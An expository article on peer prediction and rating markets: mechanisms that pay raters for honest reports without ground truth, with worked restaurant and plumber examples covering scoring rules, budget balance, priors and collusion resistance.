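# Peer prediction and rating markets: paying for honest ratings when no answer can be checked

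## Why honest ratings are hard to pay for

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to rate things honestly when nobody can check the ratings. When a diner gives a restaurant four stars, or a referee recommends a paper, there is no verified answer to compare the rating with, so these methods score each rater against other raters. Rating markets use prices for the same purpose. A rater buys a stake in an item or in its rating, and her profit depends on what later raters do. In both, a rater is a person or program that experiences an item and reports a rating of it. The center is the party that collects the reports and makes the payments.

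Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, named peer prediction and described two problems that any rating system faces. The first is underprovision, meaning that people provide too few ratings, because forming and reporting an opinion takes effort and the benefit goes to others. The second is dishonesty. Raters may want to be nice, fear retaliation, or have a friend who owns the restaurant they are rating.

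### Too few ratings

Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *The Market for Evaluations*, illustrate the first problem with two people and a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Trying it yields a gain of 10 if it is good and a loss of 12 if it is bad, so whoever goes first loses 1 on average. The other person can wait to hear whether it is good, buy it only if it is, and gain 5 on average. Together they would gain 4 on average if one of them went first. But each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither tries the product and both gain nothing.

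Any payment between 1 and 5 from the one who waits to the one who tries would fix this. With many people, a center has to collect the money. A mechanism is budget-balanced if its payments to raters equal the payments it collects from them. Avery and colleagues show that it may be impossible to balance the budget while also charging the same price to everyone who takes the same action and making sure nobody loses by joining. Suppose the best plan has Ann try the product at an expected loss of 7, and her verdict is worth 5 to Bob and 3 to Carol. Ann needs at least 7. Carol will pay at most 3, so if Bob pays the same price, the center collects at most 6. The center can get the missing 1 from outside, charge Bob more (if it knows what the verdict is worth to him), or sell subscriptions before people know how much they will want the product.

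Real raters give more feedback than the model predicts. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample of eBay transactions in which more than half drew feedback. But Avery and colleagues point out that where trying an item is expensive, the shortage of ratings is worse for good products with bad early reviews, because they stop finding customers who could correct those reviews. Bad products with good early reviews keep finding customers who discover the truth.

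Their paper assumes that people report honestly. Its payments do not depend on what the rater says, so she earns nothing extra by lying or by being careful. If she would rather please the seller, she can do so without losing any money.

### Scoring a forecast when the outcome is known

Paying for honesty is much easier when the truth comes out later. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about weather forecasters "playing the system", that is, working out which forecast would score best, which is often easier than working out the weather. His answer was a quadratic penalty. If a forecaster announces a probability $q$ of rain, and $E$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, then her penalty is

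$$(q-E)^2 + \big((1-q)-(1-E)\big)^2 = 2(q-E)^2.$$

Suppose she privately believes the chance of rain is 70%. The table compares her expected penalty with her expected pay under another rule that looks just as sensible, which pays her a dollar times the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

| Announced chance of rain | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected pay under the simple rule (higher is better) |
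|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% | 0.42 | $0.58 |
| 90% | 0.50 | $0.66 |
| 100% | 0.60 | $0.70 |

The simple rule pays her to exaggerate, but Brier's rule does not. If she believes the probability is $p$ and announces $q$, her expected penalty is $2p(1-p) + 2(q-p)^2$. The first term does not depend on her announcement, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the forecaster's expected payment is highest only when she states her true belief. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Multiplying such a rule by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it strictly proper, so the center can raise the stakes or turn a penalty into a fee paid to her.

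The score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. It rained three times in Brier's sample of ten forecasts. Someone with no skill who gave a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored a better 0.19.

### When only other ratings are left

Most ratings can't be checked against a known outcome, and Miller and colleagues list the reasons. A product's quality may have no objective measure. How often a machine breaks down is objective, but only its owners know. An admissions committee member with a veto can make her own low rating come true. Some outcomes arrive too late to motivate raters now. The center collecting the ratings could ask other people to rate them, as the discussion site Slashdot did, but then somebody would have to check those people too, so the center can only judge each report against the others.

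A rater's signal is what she privately observed, such as a bad meal at a restaurant, as opposed to what she reports. Her prior is what she believed about the restaurant and about other people's reports before the meal, and her posterior is what she believes after it. The center scores her report by comparing it with the report of another rater, called the reference rater. This can work only if a bad meal and a good meal leave her with different beliefs about the reference rater's signal, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance.

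The obvious scheme, paying two raters when they agree, can reward false reports. Suppose a diner has a bad meal at a restaurant with hundreds of glowing reviews. She will think a little less of the place, but one bad meal is weak evidence against hundreds of good ones, so she will still expect the next diner to report a good meal. If her pay depends on matching that report, she should also report a good meal, and the center never learns about her bad one. Avery and colleagues had already warned that pay for matching would produce "Yes Men", a term they took from the economist Canice Prendergast.

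A popular online game used this kind of pay. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes the ESP game, in which two randomly paired strangers see the same image and type words until they earn points by matching on one. Nobody asks them to describe the image. The agreed word becomes a label for the image, and later pairs who see that image can't use it. In four months, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Fifteen outsiders looked at the first six labels on each of twenty images. On average, they said they would use about five of the six to describe the image, and they rarely found an unrelated one. According to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011.

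The labels were accurate but rather dull. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber observed in *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2009) that in Google's version, a player who recognises an oak does better to type "tree", because her partner is much more likely to type it too. They wrote a program that played without looking at the image, guessing only from the taboo words and from which labels tend to occur together. It matched its human partner on 69% of images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word, so a match is poor evidence that a player looked at the image. They proposed giving more points for labels that are hard for such a program to predict, so that "red" would earn little beside "sunset" and "sky" but more beside "face" and "nose".

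Von Ahn and Dabbish also foresaw two kinds of cheating that reviews share:

- Collusion is coordination among raters on their reports, with or without side payments. A large group of players could agree to type "a" for every image. Likewise, twenty members of a chat group could give every restaurant five stars and collect the bonus for agreeing without leaving home. If an owner pays them to include his restaurant, that is a side payment.
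- Sybil identities are several accounts that one party controls and that pass for independent raters. In the game, a player might end up as her own partner. On a review site, an owner could open thirty accounts, praise his own restaurant thirty times, and collect the bonus as well as the customers.

To guard against cheating, the game paired players at random, checked that partners had different internet addresses, and used recordings of earlier players as partners if pairs suddenly began agreeing too fast. Random pairing works well when there are only a few cheats among thousands of players, but it does little for a restaurant with eight reviews if the owner wrote six of them. A balanced budget helps a little, since raters whose payments sum to zero cannot all gain by colluding, but Miller and colleagues leave open whether some could gain at the expense of the rest.

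### How strong a promise of honesty

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each rater's best choice. This definition doesn't specify what the other raters are doing, and the literature is imprecise about this. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) warns that "truthful" by itself has a range of meanings.

The weakest version is a truthful equilibrium, in which everyone reports honestly and nobody gains by deviating alone. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), on eliciting comparisons between items, requires a strict one, where any lone deviation lowers the rater's expected pay. A flat fee per review meets only the weaker standard, because it pays the same whatever raters report and so makes every way of reporting an equilibrium, including honesty.

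A mechanism with a strict truthful equilibrium may also have an uninformative one, in which raters' reports do not depend on what they saw and no rater gains by deviating alone. For example, if raters are paid for agreeing and everyone reports "five stars", a lone dissenter loses money. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that almost every mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium. If raters saw nothing and chose among a finite number of reports purely for the money, a standard theorem of game theory guarantees that their game would have an equilibrium, possibly one in which they pick at random. The same strategies are still an equilibrium when raters can see what they are rating, because payments depend only on the reports, and a rater gains nothing by using what she sees while the others ignore what they see.

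In the original peer-prediction method, some dishonest equilibria pay better than honesty. A stricter standard therefore requires honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium, in the hope that raters will settle there. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, achieve this for ratings with two possible signals. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, separate strong truthfulness, where the honest equilibrium pays strictly the most, from informed truthfulness, where nothing pays more than honesty and reporting without looking pays strictly less. Informed truthfulness allows ties, and some ties are hard to avoid. If all raters swap "good" and "bad", their reports agree and disagree exactly as often as honest ones would. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation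 without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms, whoever runs the mechanism cannot make honesty pay strictly more than every such relabelling without knowing the prior.

An even stronger goal is to make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a rater's best choice whatever the others do. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) pursues this goal for raters who each answer several questions, again with an exception for relabelling.

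These guarantees normally concern expected pay, which is the right measure only if a rater values each extra dollar equally. A worker who gets a bonus for passing a threshold cares about her chance of passing it. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) therefore ask that honesty improve the whole distribution of scores, so that any rater who prefers higher scores will be honest. They found that no existing mechanism naturally did this without strong assumptions, and built one that does for ratings with two possible signals.

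### What payments cannot do without assumptions

Even a strict truthful equilibrium, in which honesty pays strictly more than lying, cannot always be guaranteed. Waggoner and Chen proved that no mechanism can guarantee one if the payment rule uses only the reports and the designer assumes nothing about what the raters know. Their proof needs just one expert among people who know less, such as one diner in a group who can tell when the wine is corked. The other diners report the same thing whether or not the wine is corked, so the report that pays the expert most is also the same in both cases. No payment rule can therefore give her a strict reason to report the difference.

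Waggoner and Chen conclude that a designer must either know something about the raters' information or restrict the kinds of information they may have. This limit is most severe for the raters a center most wants to hear from, such as the wine expert. For her, knowledge alone would not be enough. Miller and colleagues assume that the center knows the raters' common prior, but they also require stochastic relevance, and her signal does not help predict what the other diners will report.

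Plain agreement pay makes no such assumptions, so it cannot guarantee honesty, yet the ESP game collected over a million useful labels. Waggoner and Chen explain this by arguing that agreement pay elicits common knowledge, which is what all the raters know, all know that the others know, and so on without end. They show that under output agreement, meaning any scheme in which two raters earn more the closer their reports are, giving the right answer according to common knowledge can be a strict equilibrium. Two strangers labeling a picture of an oak have common knowledge that it is a tree, but not that it is an oak. Two botanists might also have common knowledge that it is an oak, so a center can get more specific answers by choosing its raters. Von Ahn and Dabbish similarly suggested that students shown photographs of their university's staff might type names where strangers would type "man"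 or "woman".

Raters may still conclude that they should give an answer they know is wrong. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, a restaurant's kitchen is good with probability 0.40, poor but well disguised with probability 0.35, and obviously poor with probability 0.25. Rater 1 can always tell good from poor but cannot tell whether a poor kitchen would fool anyone else. Rater 2 recognises a poor kitchen only when it is obvious; otherwise she thinks "good" is slightly more likely and says so. When rater 1 sees a poor kitchen, she reasons that it is probably disguised and that rater 2 will therefore say "good", so she says "good" too. Rater 1 now always says "good", and rater 2's best reply is to do the same. As a result, both say "good" even when the kitchen is obviously poor and each is certain that it is poor.

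Waggoner and Chen do not claim that people reason this way. They also show that the problem depends on what raters are asked. If raters estimate an average and lose pay in proportion to the squared distance between their estimates, the same chain of second-guessing leads them to the average that common knowledge supports.

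## Scoring a rating by how well it predicts the next one

Paying a rater for agreeing with another rater can lead her to hide an unusual experience. Miller and colleagues proposed paying her instead for how well her report predicts the other rater's. She reports only her signal, and the center calculates what someone with that signal should expect the other rater to report.

Their peer-prediction method runs as follows:

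1. The rater reports her signal, for example "good" or "bad".
2. The center chooses a reference rater and computes how likely each of that rater's possible reports is, given the first rater's signal.
3. The reference rater reports. The center applies a strictly proper scoring rule to the forecast it computed and pays the first rater the score.

To compute the forecast, the center needs a model of how ratings arise. Miller and colleagues assume that an item has a fixed quality, or type, $t$, which nobody observes directly. The raters and the center share a prior $p(t)$, and they all know the probability $f(s\mid t)$ that an item of type $t$ gives a rater the signal $s$. Given the type, raters' signals are independent. When a rater reports $s$, the center updates the prior by Bayes' rule and forecasts the reference rater's signal $s'$:

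$$g(s'\mid s)=\sum_t f(s'\mid t)\,\frac{f(s\mid t)\,p(t)}{\Pr(s)}.$$

In their example, an item is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Suppose the items are restaurants. A high-quality restaurant serves a diner a good meal with probability 0.85 and a low-quality one with probability 0.45, so 65% of meals are good. After a bad meal, the probability that the next diner has a good one is

$$0.85\times\frac{0.15\times 0.5}{0.35}+0.45\times\frac{0.55\times 0.5}{0.35}\approx 0.54.$$

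After a good meal it is 0.71. (The 2004 working paper once misprints this as 0.51, but uses 0.71 in its later calculations.) Even a diner who has just eaten badly therefore expects the next meal to be good, and if the center paid for agreement, she would say "good". The logarithmic rule gives her these scores instead:

| Her report | Forecast that the next diner says "good" | Score if the next diner says "good" | Score if the next diner says "bad" |
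|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "bad" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

After a bad meal, she expects $0.54\times(-0.62)+0.46\times(-0.78)=-0.69$ from honesty and $0.54\times(-0.34)+0.46\times(-1.24)=-0.75$ from lying. After a good meal, honesty gives her −0.60 and lying −0.67.

A "bad" report is still a forecast that the next diner will probably be happy, only a less confident one than "good", so it scores better if that diner is happy. Under the logarithmic rule, she should say "good" only if she thinks the next diner has more than about a 63% chance of a good meal. That threshold lies between her estimates of 54% after a bad meal and 71% after a good one, so she does best by reporting honestly. Agreement pay puts the threshold at 50%, below both estimates, so she says "good" whatever she ate.

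### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The proof is short. Suppose the reference rater is honest and the first rater saw $s$. If she announces $a$, her expected payment is

$$\sum_{s'} g(s'\mid s)\,R(s'\mid a),$$

where $R(s'\mid a)$ is the score of the forecast $g(\cdot\mid a)$ when the reference rater reports $s'$. Because the rule is strictly proper, this sum is highest only when the forecast matches her true belief $g(\cdot\mid s)$. Stochastic relevance means that no other signal produces the same forecast, so she can get that forecast only by announcing $s$. The same argument applies to every rater. If everyone else is honest, each of them loses by lying, and honesty is a strict equilibrium.

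Under the logarithmic rule, lying costs her on average

$$\sum_{s'} g(s'\mid s)\,\ln\frac{g(s'\mid s)}{g(s'\mid a)},$$

which is positive whenever the two forecasts differ. Miller and colleagues show that two signals lead to the same forecast only by coincidence, for instance if the probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. But the two forecasts can be very close, and then honesty pays only slightly more than lying.

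The model also requires an item's quality to stay the same from one rater to the next. That suits a film or a camera better than an eBay seller, who can give good service until his reputation is secure and then stop.

The proof does not rule out other equilibria. In the example, diners who all say "good" without eating score −0.34 each, which is higher than they would score by being honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews the first experiment on the method, in which paid online workers soon coordinated on false reports that earned them more.

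### Covering effort and outside interests

As with any strictly proper rule, the center can multiply every score by a positive number $\alpha$ and add a constant. The constant can ensure that nobody ends up owing money, and $\alpha$ lets the center pay for effort. Let $Z(1)$ be a rater's expected score if she tries the item and reports honestly, and $Z(0)$ the best she can expect if she reports without trying it. If trying and reporting cost her $c$, she will do both when

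$$\alpha>\frac{c}{Z(1)-Z(0)}.$$

Miller and colleagues prove that such an $\alpha$ always exists, because better information improves her forecast.

The multiplier $\alpha$ may have to be large. In the restaurant example, a diner who hasn't eaten should say "good", since 65% is just above the 63% threshold. Eating there changes her report only if the meal is bad, which happens 35% of the time. An honest report then raises her expected score by about 0.064, so eating there raises it by only about 0.022 on average. If eating attentively and writing the review cost her $1 of effort, $\alpha$ has to be about 45 to cover it. If the center also adds a constant large enough to keep every payment from being negative, a "good" report pays about $40 if the next diner agrees and nothing otherwise, while a "bad" report pays $28 if the next diner says "good" and $21 if not. An honest diner then earns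 about $27 on average for $1 of effort. The center can save money by adding a smaller constant, but some honest diners will then owe it money, and the gap between the best and worst payments will still be $40.

Raters can also choose how hard to try. A referee might read a paper once or check every proof. A larger $\alpha$ never makes her try less. If each extra bit of care improves her expected score by less than the one before, the center can choose an $\alpha$ that gets exactly the care it wants. Without such pay, some people make little effort. Slashdot's staff noticed moderators entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called it "vote dumping".

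The same multiplier can outweigh a conflict of interest. If a restaurant owner offers a diner $5 to say "good" after a bad meal, an $\alpha$ of about 80 makes honesty worth slightly more than the bribe, but it also puts a gap of about $72 between the best and worst payments. The center has to guess the largest bribe in advance, and an $\alpha$ large enough to beat bribes may lead raters to put in more effort than their reviews are worth. Miller and colleagues note that choosing reviewers at random, keeping reports anonymous and excluding reviewers with a stake in the outcome can also reduce such conflicts.

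### Balancing the budget

With at least three raters, the center can run the scheme without outside money by having each rater pay for another rater's score, as long as her own report doesn't affect that score. If Ann had to pay for the score of a rater whose forecast the center checks against her report, she could save money by changing her report to lower that score.

Let $r(i)$ be the reference rater for rater $i$, and let $\tau_i^*$ be the score $i$ earns. The center assigns rater $i$ to fund another rater, $b(i)$, whose reference rater is not $i$. Each rater funds exactly one other. Rater $i$'s net payment is

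$$\tau_i=\tau_i^*\big(a_i,a_{r(i)}\big)-\tau_{b(i)}^*\big(a_{b(i)},a_{r(b(i))}\big).$$

Because everyone reports at the same time, $i$'s report can't change the second term, so her incentives stay the same. The net payments sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose the center scores Ann against Bob, Bob against Carol, and Carol against Ann, and each person funds the score of the person they are scored against. If Ann and Carol report "good" and Bob reports "bad", Ann scores −1.24, Bob −0.62 and Carol −0.34. Whoever funds a negative score collects that amount, so Ann's net payment is −1.24 + 0.62 = −0.62. Bob's is −0.28 and Carol's is +0.90. With $\alpha$ at 45, Ann pays $28, Bob pays $12 and Carol receives $40, though all three may have been honest.

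If all scores have the same expected value, each rater expects to receive as much as she pays, so she expects no net payment for her effort. Once she joins, she does best to eat attentively and report honestly, but she has no financial reason to join. A rater who knows her judgment is less precise than other people's expects to lose money. The money to make joining worthwhile has to come from outside the group, for instance from the people who read the reviews.

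Even a rater who was happy to join may refuse to pay after an unlucky result. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a bond or entry fee in advance, as large as the worst possible penalty (about $56 in the example), and returning it along with her net payment. The bond prevents her from refusing to pay a loss, but it does not make joining more attractive. The center could instead threaten to exclude anyone who does not pay. If it awards points instead of money, as chess federations do with ratings, it can deduct them.

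### Rating one after another

Simultaneous reports make the accounting easy, but a diner usually wants to read reviews before choosing a restaurant. *Eliciting Honest Feedback in Electronic Markets* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002), the earliest version of the method, already scored each buyer on how well her report predicted a later buyer's. In the 2004 paper, rater 1 reports first. The center publishes her report and updates everyone's beliefs about the item, which become the prior for rater 2. It scores rater $i$ against rater $i+1$ and charges the payment to rater $i+2$, who has no part in that comparison. From the third rater on, each rater's net payment is $\tau_i^*-\tau_{i-2}^*$. Raters 1 and 2 don't fund anyone else's payment, so the budget is slightly out of balance, and the center can recover any shortfall with a small fee on later raters.

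Publishing the reports makes them more useful, but it can also weaken the incentive to be honest. In the restaurant example, lying after a bad meal lowers the first diner's expected score by about 0.06. If five diners before her have said "good", the loss is only about 0.007, and after ten, about 0.00002. With $\alpha$ at 45, that last loss is worth less than a tenth of a cent. By then everyone is nearly certain that the restaurant is of high quality, so one bad meal hardly changes the forecast for the next diner. Unlike agreement pay, peer prediction gives diners a strict reason to report a bad meal at a restaurant with glowing reviews, but the center would have to increase the payments enormously to make that reason matter.

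A sequence that ends can also leave every rater without a reason to be honest. Suppose ten people review a restaurant. Nobody comes after rater 10, so the center has nothing to score her against. She has no reason to lie, but no reason to be careful or even to report. Rater 9's pay depends on how well her rating predicts rater 10's, so if rater 10's report is worthless, rater 9 has no reason to be honest. The same reasoning applies to rater 8, and so on back to rater 1.

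Miller and colleagues fix this by joining the last three raters in a ring. The center scores rater 8 against rater 9, rater 9 against rater 10, and rater 10 against rater 8, and withholds their reports until it has all three. To balance the budget exactly, it can divide all ten raters into rings, such as 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, with the members of each ring funding one another's scores. A ring needs at least three members because each rater needs one person to predict and another to fund her score. Raters can read reports from earlier rings before submitting their own, but not reports from others in their ring.

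### Raters who dislike risk

So far, we have assumed that raters care only about their average pay. In the dollar version of the example, "bad" is the safe report, paying $28 or $21, while "good" pays $40 or nothing. A diner who wants to avoid getting nothing may report "bad" even after an excellent meal.

If the center knows how she values money, it can adjust the payments so that her satisfaction, rather than her pay, follows the scoring rule. If it doesn't, it can give her a chance to win a fixed prize instead. Suppose the lowest score never wins, the highest always wins, and the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the score between them. After a bad meal, she has a 61% chance of winning if she rates honestly and a 54% chance if she lies. After a good meal, the chances are 71% and 64%. She prefers the higher chance however she feels about risk. Miller and colleagues cite experiments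 in which such lotteries worked reasonably well, especially when people understood them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the lottery works for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, not just people who dislike risk. But the lottery adds luck to the payments, which makes them less informative about a rater's effort. When each rater answers many questions, Zhang and colleagues recover some of this information by splitting the questions into groups, running a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

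Another way to reduce risk is to score the rater against several reference raters and pay her the average. This reduces the risk that comes from which diner she has to predict, but not the risk that comes from uncertainty about the restaurant itself. The scoring rule also affects risk. When signals follow a normal distribution, the quadratic rule's payments have about 24% more variance than the logarithmic rule's for the same effort. However, the logarithmic rule puts no limit on how much a rater can lose when her forecast gave a very low probability to what happened.

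### Raters who know more than they report

Differences in taste make the next rating harder to predict. A fan of action films may dislike most romantic comedies, so her low rating of one is little help in predicting how a fan of comedies will rate it. The center then has to know each rater's type and how each type responds to each kind of film. Miller and colleagues suggest learning this from past ratings. A recommender system that predicts an average of 4.27 stars for a particular viewer could instead predict a 40% chance of five stars, a 30% chance of four, and so on.

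It is harder to get an honest rating from someone who knows something about the other raters. An economist on a grant panel may like a proposal but know enough computer science to see that the computer scientists will hate it. If the center asks only for her own opinion and scores her against a computer scientist's rating, she may score higher by reporting a lower opinion than she holds. This is the Yes Man problem again, and Miller and colleagues say that no scoring rule can separate a Yes Man's own view from his guess about the boss's.

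The center could ask each panelist to judge the proposal separately from the point of view of each discipline, or ask diners to rate food, decor and service. This works if nothing else the rater noticed, such as how crowded the restaurant was, would help her predict the other ratings. She may also be unable to exploit such extra knowledge if she can't tell whom the center will score her against. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that if raters can observe more than one signal, no universal peer-prediction mechanism makes honesty the best equilibrium for every rater in all the settings where honest reporting is possible.

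Even a rater with no inside knowledge has to summarize a whole evening in one to five stars. Miller and colleagues show how to get her to choose the right number of stars when there are only two types of item and higher signals are always stronger evidence of the better type. The center divides the range of possible beliefs, from certainly bad to certainly good, into equal parts, one for each number of stars, and treats her rating as a report of the midpoint of its part. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast's expected score falls as it moves away from her true belief, so she picks the rating whose midpoint is closest to that belief. Miller and colleagues left open whether this can be done with more than two types.

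In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose having each rater rank several items and paying her according to how many pairs she and another rater put in the same order. If Ann ranks three restaurants A, B, C and Bob ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs out of three. Chen and colleagues prove that a rater does best by ranking honestly when the others do, even if she dislikes risk and knows much more than her ranking reveals.

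This is agreement pay, and it relies on assuming that no item starts with a better reputation than another and that each rater is more likely to see two items in their true order than in reverse. If Ann prefers A to B, she should therefore expect Bob to prefer A as well. Both assumptions are plausible for a pile of anonymous essays. The first fails for a famous restaurant and an unknown one, so a diner who preferred the unknown one may still expect others to prefer the famous one.

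Raters also have to believe that honesty pays. An honest rater will sometimes lose money and may blame her honesty rather than bad luck, and few raters will check the proofs. Miller and colleagues suggest that outside experts or auditors could vouch for the system. Lehmann finds that simply telling people honest answers will earn them the most makes their answers more accurate. But he points out that what they are told may not be true, since it depends on the other raters being honest and the model being right.

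### Where the prior comes from

To compute a forecast, the center needs to know how common good restaurants are and how often each kind of restaurant serves a good meal. Miller and colleagues propose estimating both from past ratings. A site could sort its items into nine types, from those rated good 10% of the time to those rated good 90% of the time, and count the items in each. In their example, a new item starts with a 50% chance of a good rating. One good rating raises this to 59%, and a bad one after that returns it to 50%, though the center is now more confident that the item is average.

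Witkowski and Parkes (2011), in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, see a logical flaw in estimating the prior from ratings people gave before they were paid to be honest. The center can't learn the prior from those ratings unless they were honest, and if they were, it doesn't need the mechanism.

In the restaurant example, a bad history can give diners a reason to lie. Suppose owners' friends have padded the old ratings, so the center believes half of all restaurants are of high quality when diners know that only a quarter are. After a good meal, a diner thinks the next diner has a 60% chance of a good meal. That is below the 63% threshold implied by the center's mistaken prior, so she does better by saying "bad". The opposite error also rewards lying. If a diner knows from friends that a restaurant has an 80% chance of being of high quality, she thinks the next diner has a 66% chance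 of a good meal even after her own bad one, so she does better by saying "good".

But the prior does not have to be exact. With these numbers, if the center assumes 0.5, honesty remains the best report as long as the diner's own prior is between about 0.30 and 0.74. Witkowski and Parkes describe two cases, but others fall between them. People may rate honestly for free when little is at stake, and a center could use those ratings to set payments where owners have more reason to cheat. Or unpaid ratings may be honest but too few, and the center may want the mechanism only to get more of them. The objection is strongest where dishonesty is already common, which is also where a center most needs the mechanism.

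Even with a good history, raters must also agree with the center about what it implies. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report their own priors along with their signals. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) shows that this gives a rater no strict incentive to be honest if she reports both at once. In the paper's example, a camera has a 70% chance of being good, and a buyer has an 80% chance of being satisfied with a good camera and a 10% chance with a bad one. A disappointed buyer thinks the next buyer has a 34% chance of being satisfied. She would think the same if she had initially given the camera only a 6% chance of being good and then been satisfied with it. The center computes the same forecast from either report and pays the same for both, so she loses nothing by submitting the false one.

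She can't do this if she has to state her prior before the camera arrives, because she doesn't yet know which lie she will need. Witkowski and Parkes use this timing to build mechanisms that need no shared prior. *Learning the Prior in Minimal Peer Prediction* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2013) proposes that the center instead estimate how common each rating is from the new reports, and delay all payments until the estimate is accurate enough.

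## Payments designed to withstand collusion and fake identities

Under peer prediction, a rater does best by being honest if the others are. But the others may have agreed to report something else, and the payments may even reward them for it. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) uses a computer to search for payments that still favor honesty when raters collude or when one person runs several accounts.

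### When agreeing pays better than honesty

Their example is a plumber who is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. A good plumber does a good job 90% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time, so a new client expects a good job with probability 0.75. After a good job, she thinks the next client has an 87% chance of getting one too, compared with 39% after a bad job.

The center pays her only if her report matches another client's. A matching "good" earns $1.54 and a matching "bad" earns $2.62. If the other client is honest, she can expect the following:

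| Her experience | Expected pay for "good" | Expected pay for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good job | 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad job | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60 |

Honesty pays a dollar more than lying in both cases, so it is an equilibrium. On average, an honest client earns 0.75 × $1.34 + 0.25 × $1.60, or about $1.40. But if all clients always say "good", they earn $1.54 each, and if they always say "bad", they earn $2.62. Both of these are also equilibria, because a lone dissenter would get nothing. The clients therefore earn the most by all saying "bad", even though the plumber is probably good.

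This problem is unavoidable if the center uses only one reference report. To make honesty an equilibrium, the center must pay a client more for matching the other client's report than for not matching it, whether that report is "good" or "bad". Honest clients sometimes disagree, so on average they earn less than the larger of the two matching payments. They could collect that payment every time by agreeing in advance to both give the report that earns it.

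### Finding the cheapest payments

Jurca and Faltings treat every payment as an unknown and have a computer find the cheapest set that works. The payments in the example were found this way and cost $1.40 per honest report. A standard logarithmic scoring rule that gave honesty the same advantage of at least $1, with a constant added so that nobody ever owes money, would cost about $3.19 per honest report.

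Suppose $N$ clients report, with 1 standing for "good" and 0 for "bad". Let $\tau(r,n)$ be the payment for report $r$ when $n$ of the other $N-1$ clients say "good", and let $\Pr[n\mid s]$ be the probability of that number for a client who saw $s$, if the others are honest. The computer solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\tau}\quad & \Pr[1]\sum_{n}\Pr[n\mid 1]\,\tau(1,n)+\Pr[0]\sum_{n}\Pr[n\mid 0]\,\tau(0,n)\\
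\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{n}\Pr[n\mid 1]\big(\tau(1,n)-\tau(0,n)\big)\ge\delta,\\
& \sum_{n}\Pr[n\mid 0]\big(\tau(0,n)-\tau(1,n)\big)\ge\delta,\\
& \tau(0,n),\ \tau(1,n)\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the average cost of an honest report. The next two lines require honesty to pay at least $\delta$ more than lying, after a good job and after a bad one. The center sets $\delta$ above whatever anyone might offer for a lie. The payments grow in proportion to $\delta$, so if the plumber might pay $5 for a good review, an honest report will cost the center about $7. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many unknowns.

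Using more reference reports makes honest ratings cheaper. With four clients, the cheapest scheme pays only when all four agree, giving each client $1.55 if they all say "good" and $3.27 if they all say "bad". An honest report then costs $1.15 on average. The cost falls because three matching reports are stronger evidence of what a client experienced than one report is. A client who got a bad job estimates the chance that three others also did at about 16 times what a client who got a good job would estimate. With only one other client, the ratio is less than 5.

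Rewarding unanimity also makes collusion more tempting, since always saying "bad" now pays almost three times as much as honesty. But with several reference reports, the center can instead pay the most for agreeing with nearly everyone.

### Everyone follows the same plan

Suppose all the clients can read a blog that recommends one way of reporting to everyone, but they can't coordinate further or share their pay. They might all say "good", all say "bad", or all report the opposite of what they saw. Jurca and Faltings add a constraint on the payments to prevent each of these plans. With four clients, for example, if three say "bad", the fourth must earn more by saying "good".

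This takes at least four raters. The center has to reward a "bad" report when some number of the other reports are "good", and a "good" report when some higher number are. Neither number can be zero or all of them. With four raters, each report is compared with three others, so the center rewards "bad" when one of the three is "good" and "good" when two are.

The table compares the cheapest set of payments for the plumber with two sets that resist collusion. The second row comes from the 2007 paper, and the third from *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009). The one-cent payments can be any small positive amount.

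| Aim | Pay for "bad" if 0, 1, 2 or 3 others say "good" | Pay for "good" if 0, 1, 2 or 3 others say "good" | Average cost of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | $3.27, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, $1.55 | $1.15 |
| Honesty is the only shared plan that is an equilibrium | 0, $12.37, 0, $0.01 | $0.01, 0, $6.29, 0 | $1.82 |
| Honesty is the best-paid shared plan that is an equilibrium | $1.30, $4.52, 0, 0 | 0, 0, $1.26, $1.30 | $1.30 |

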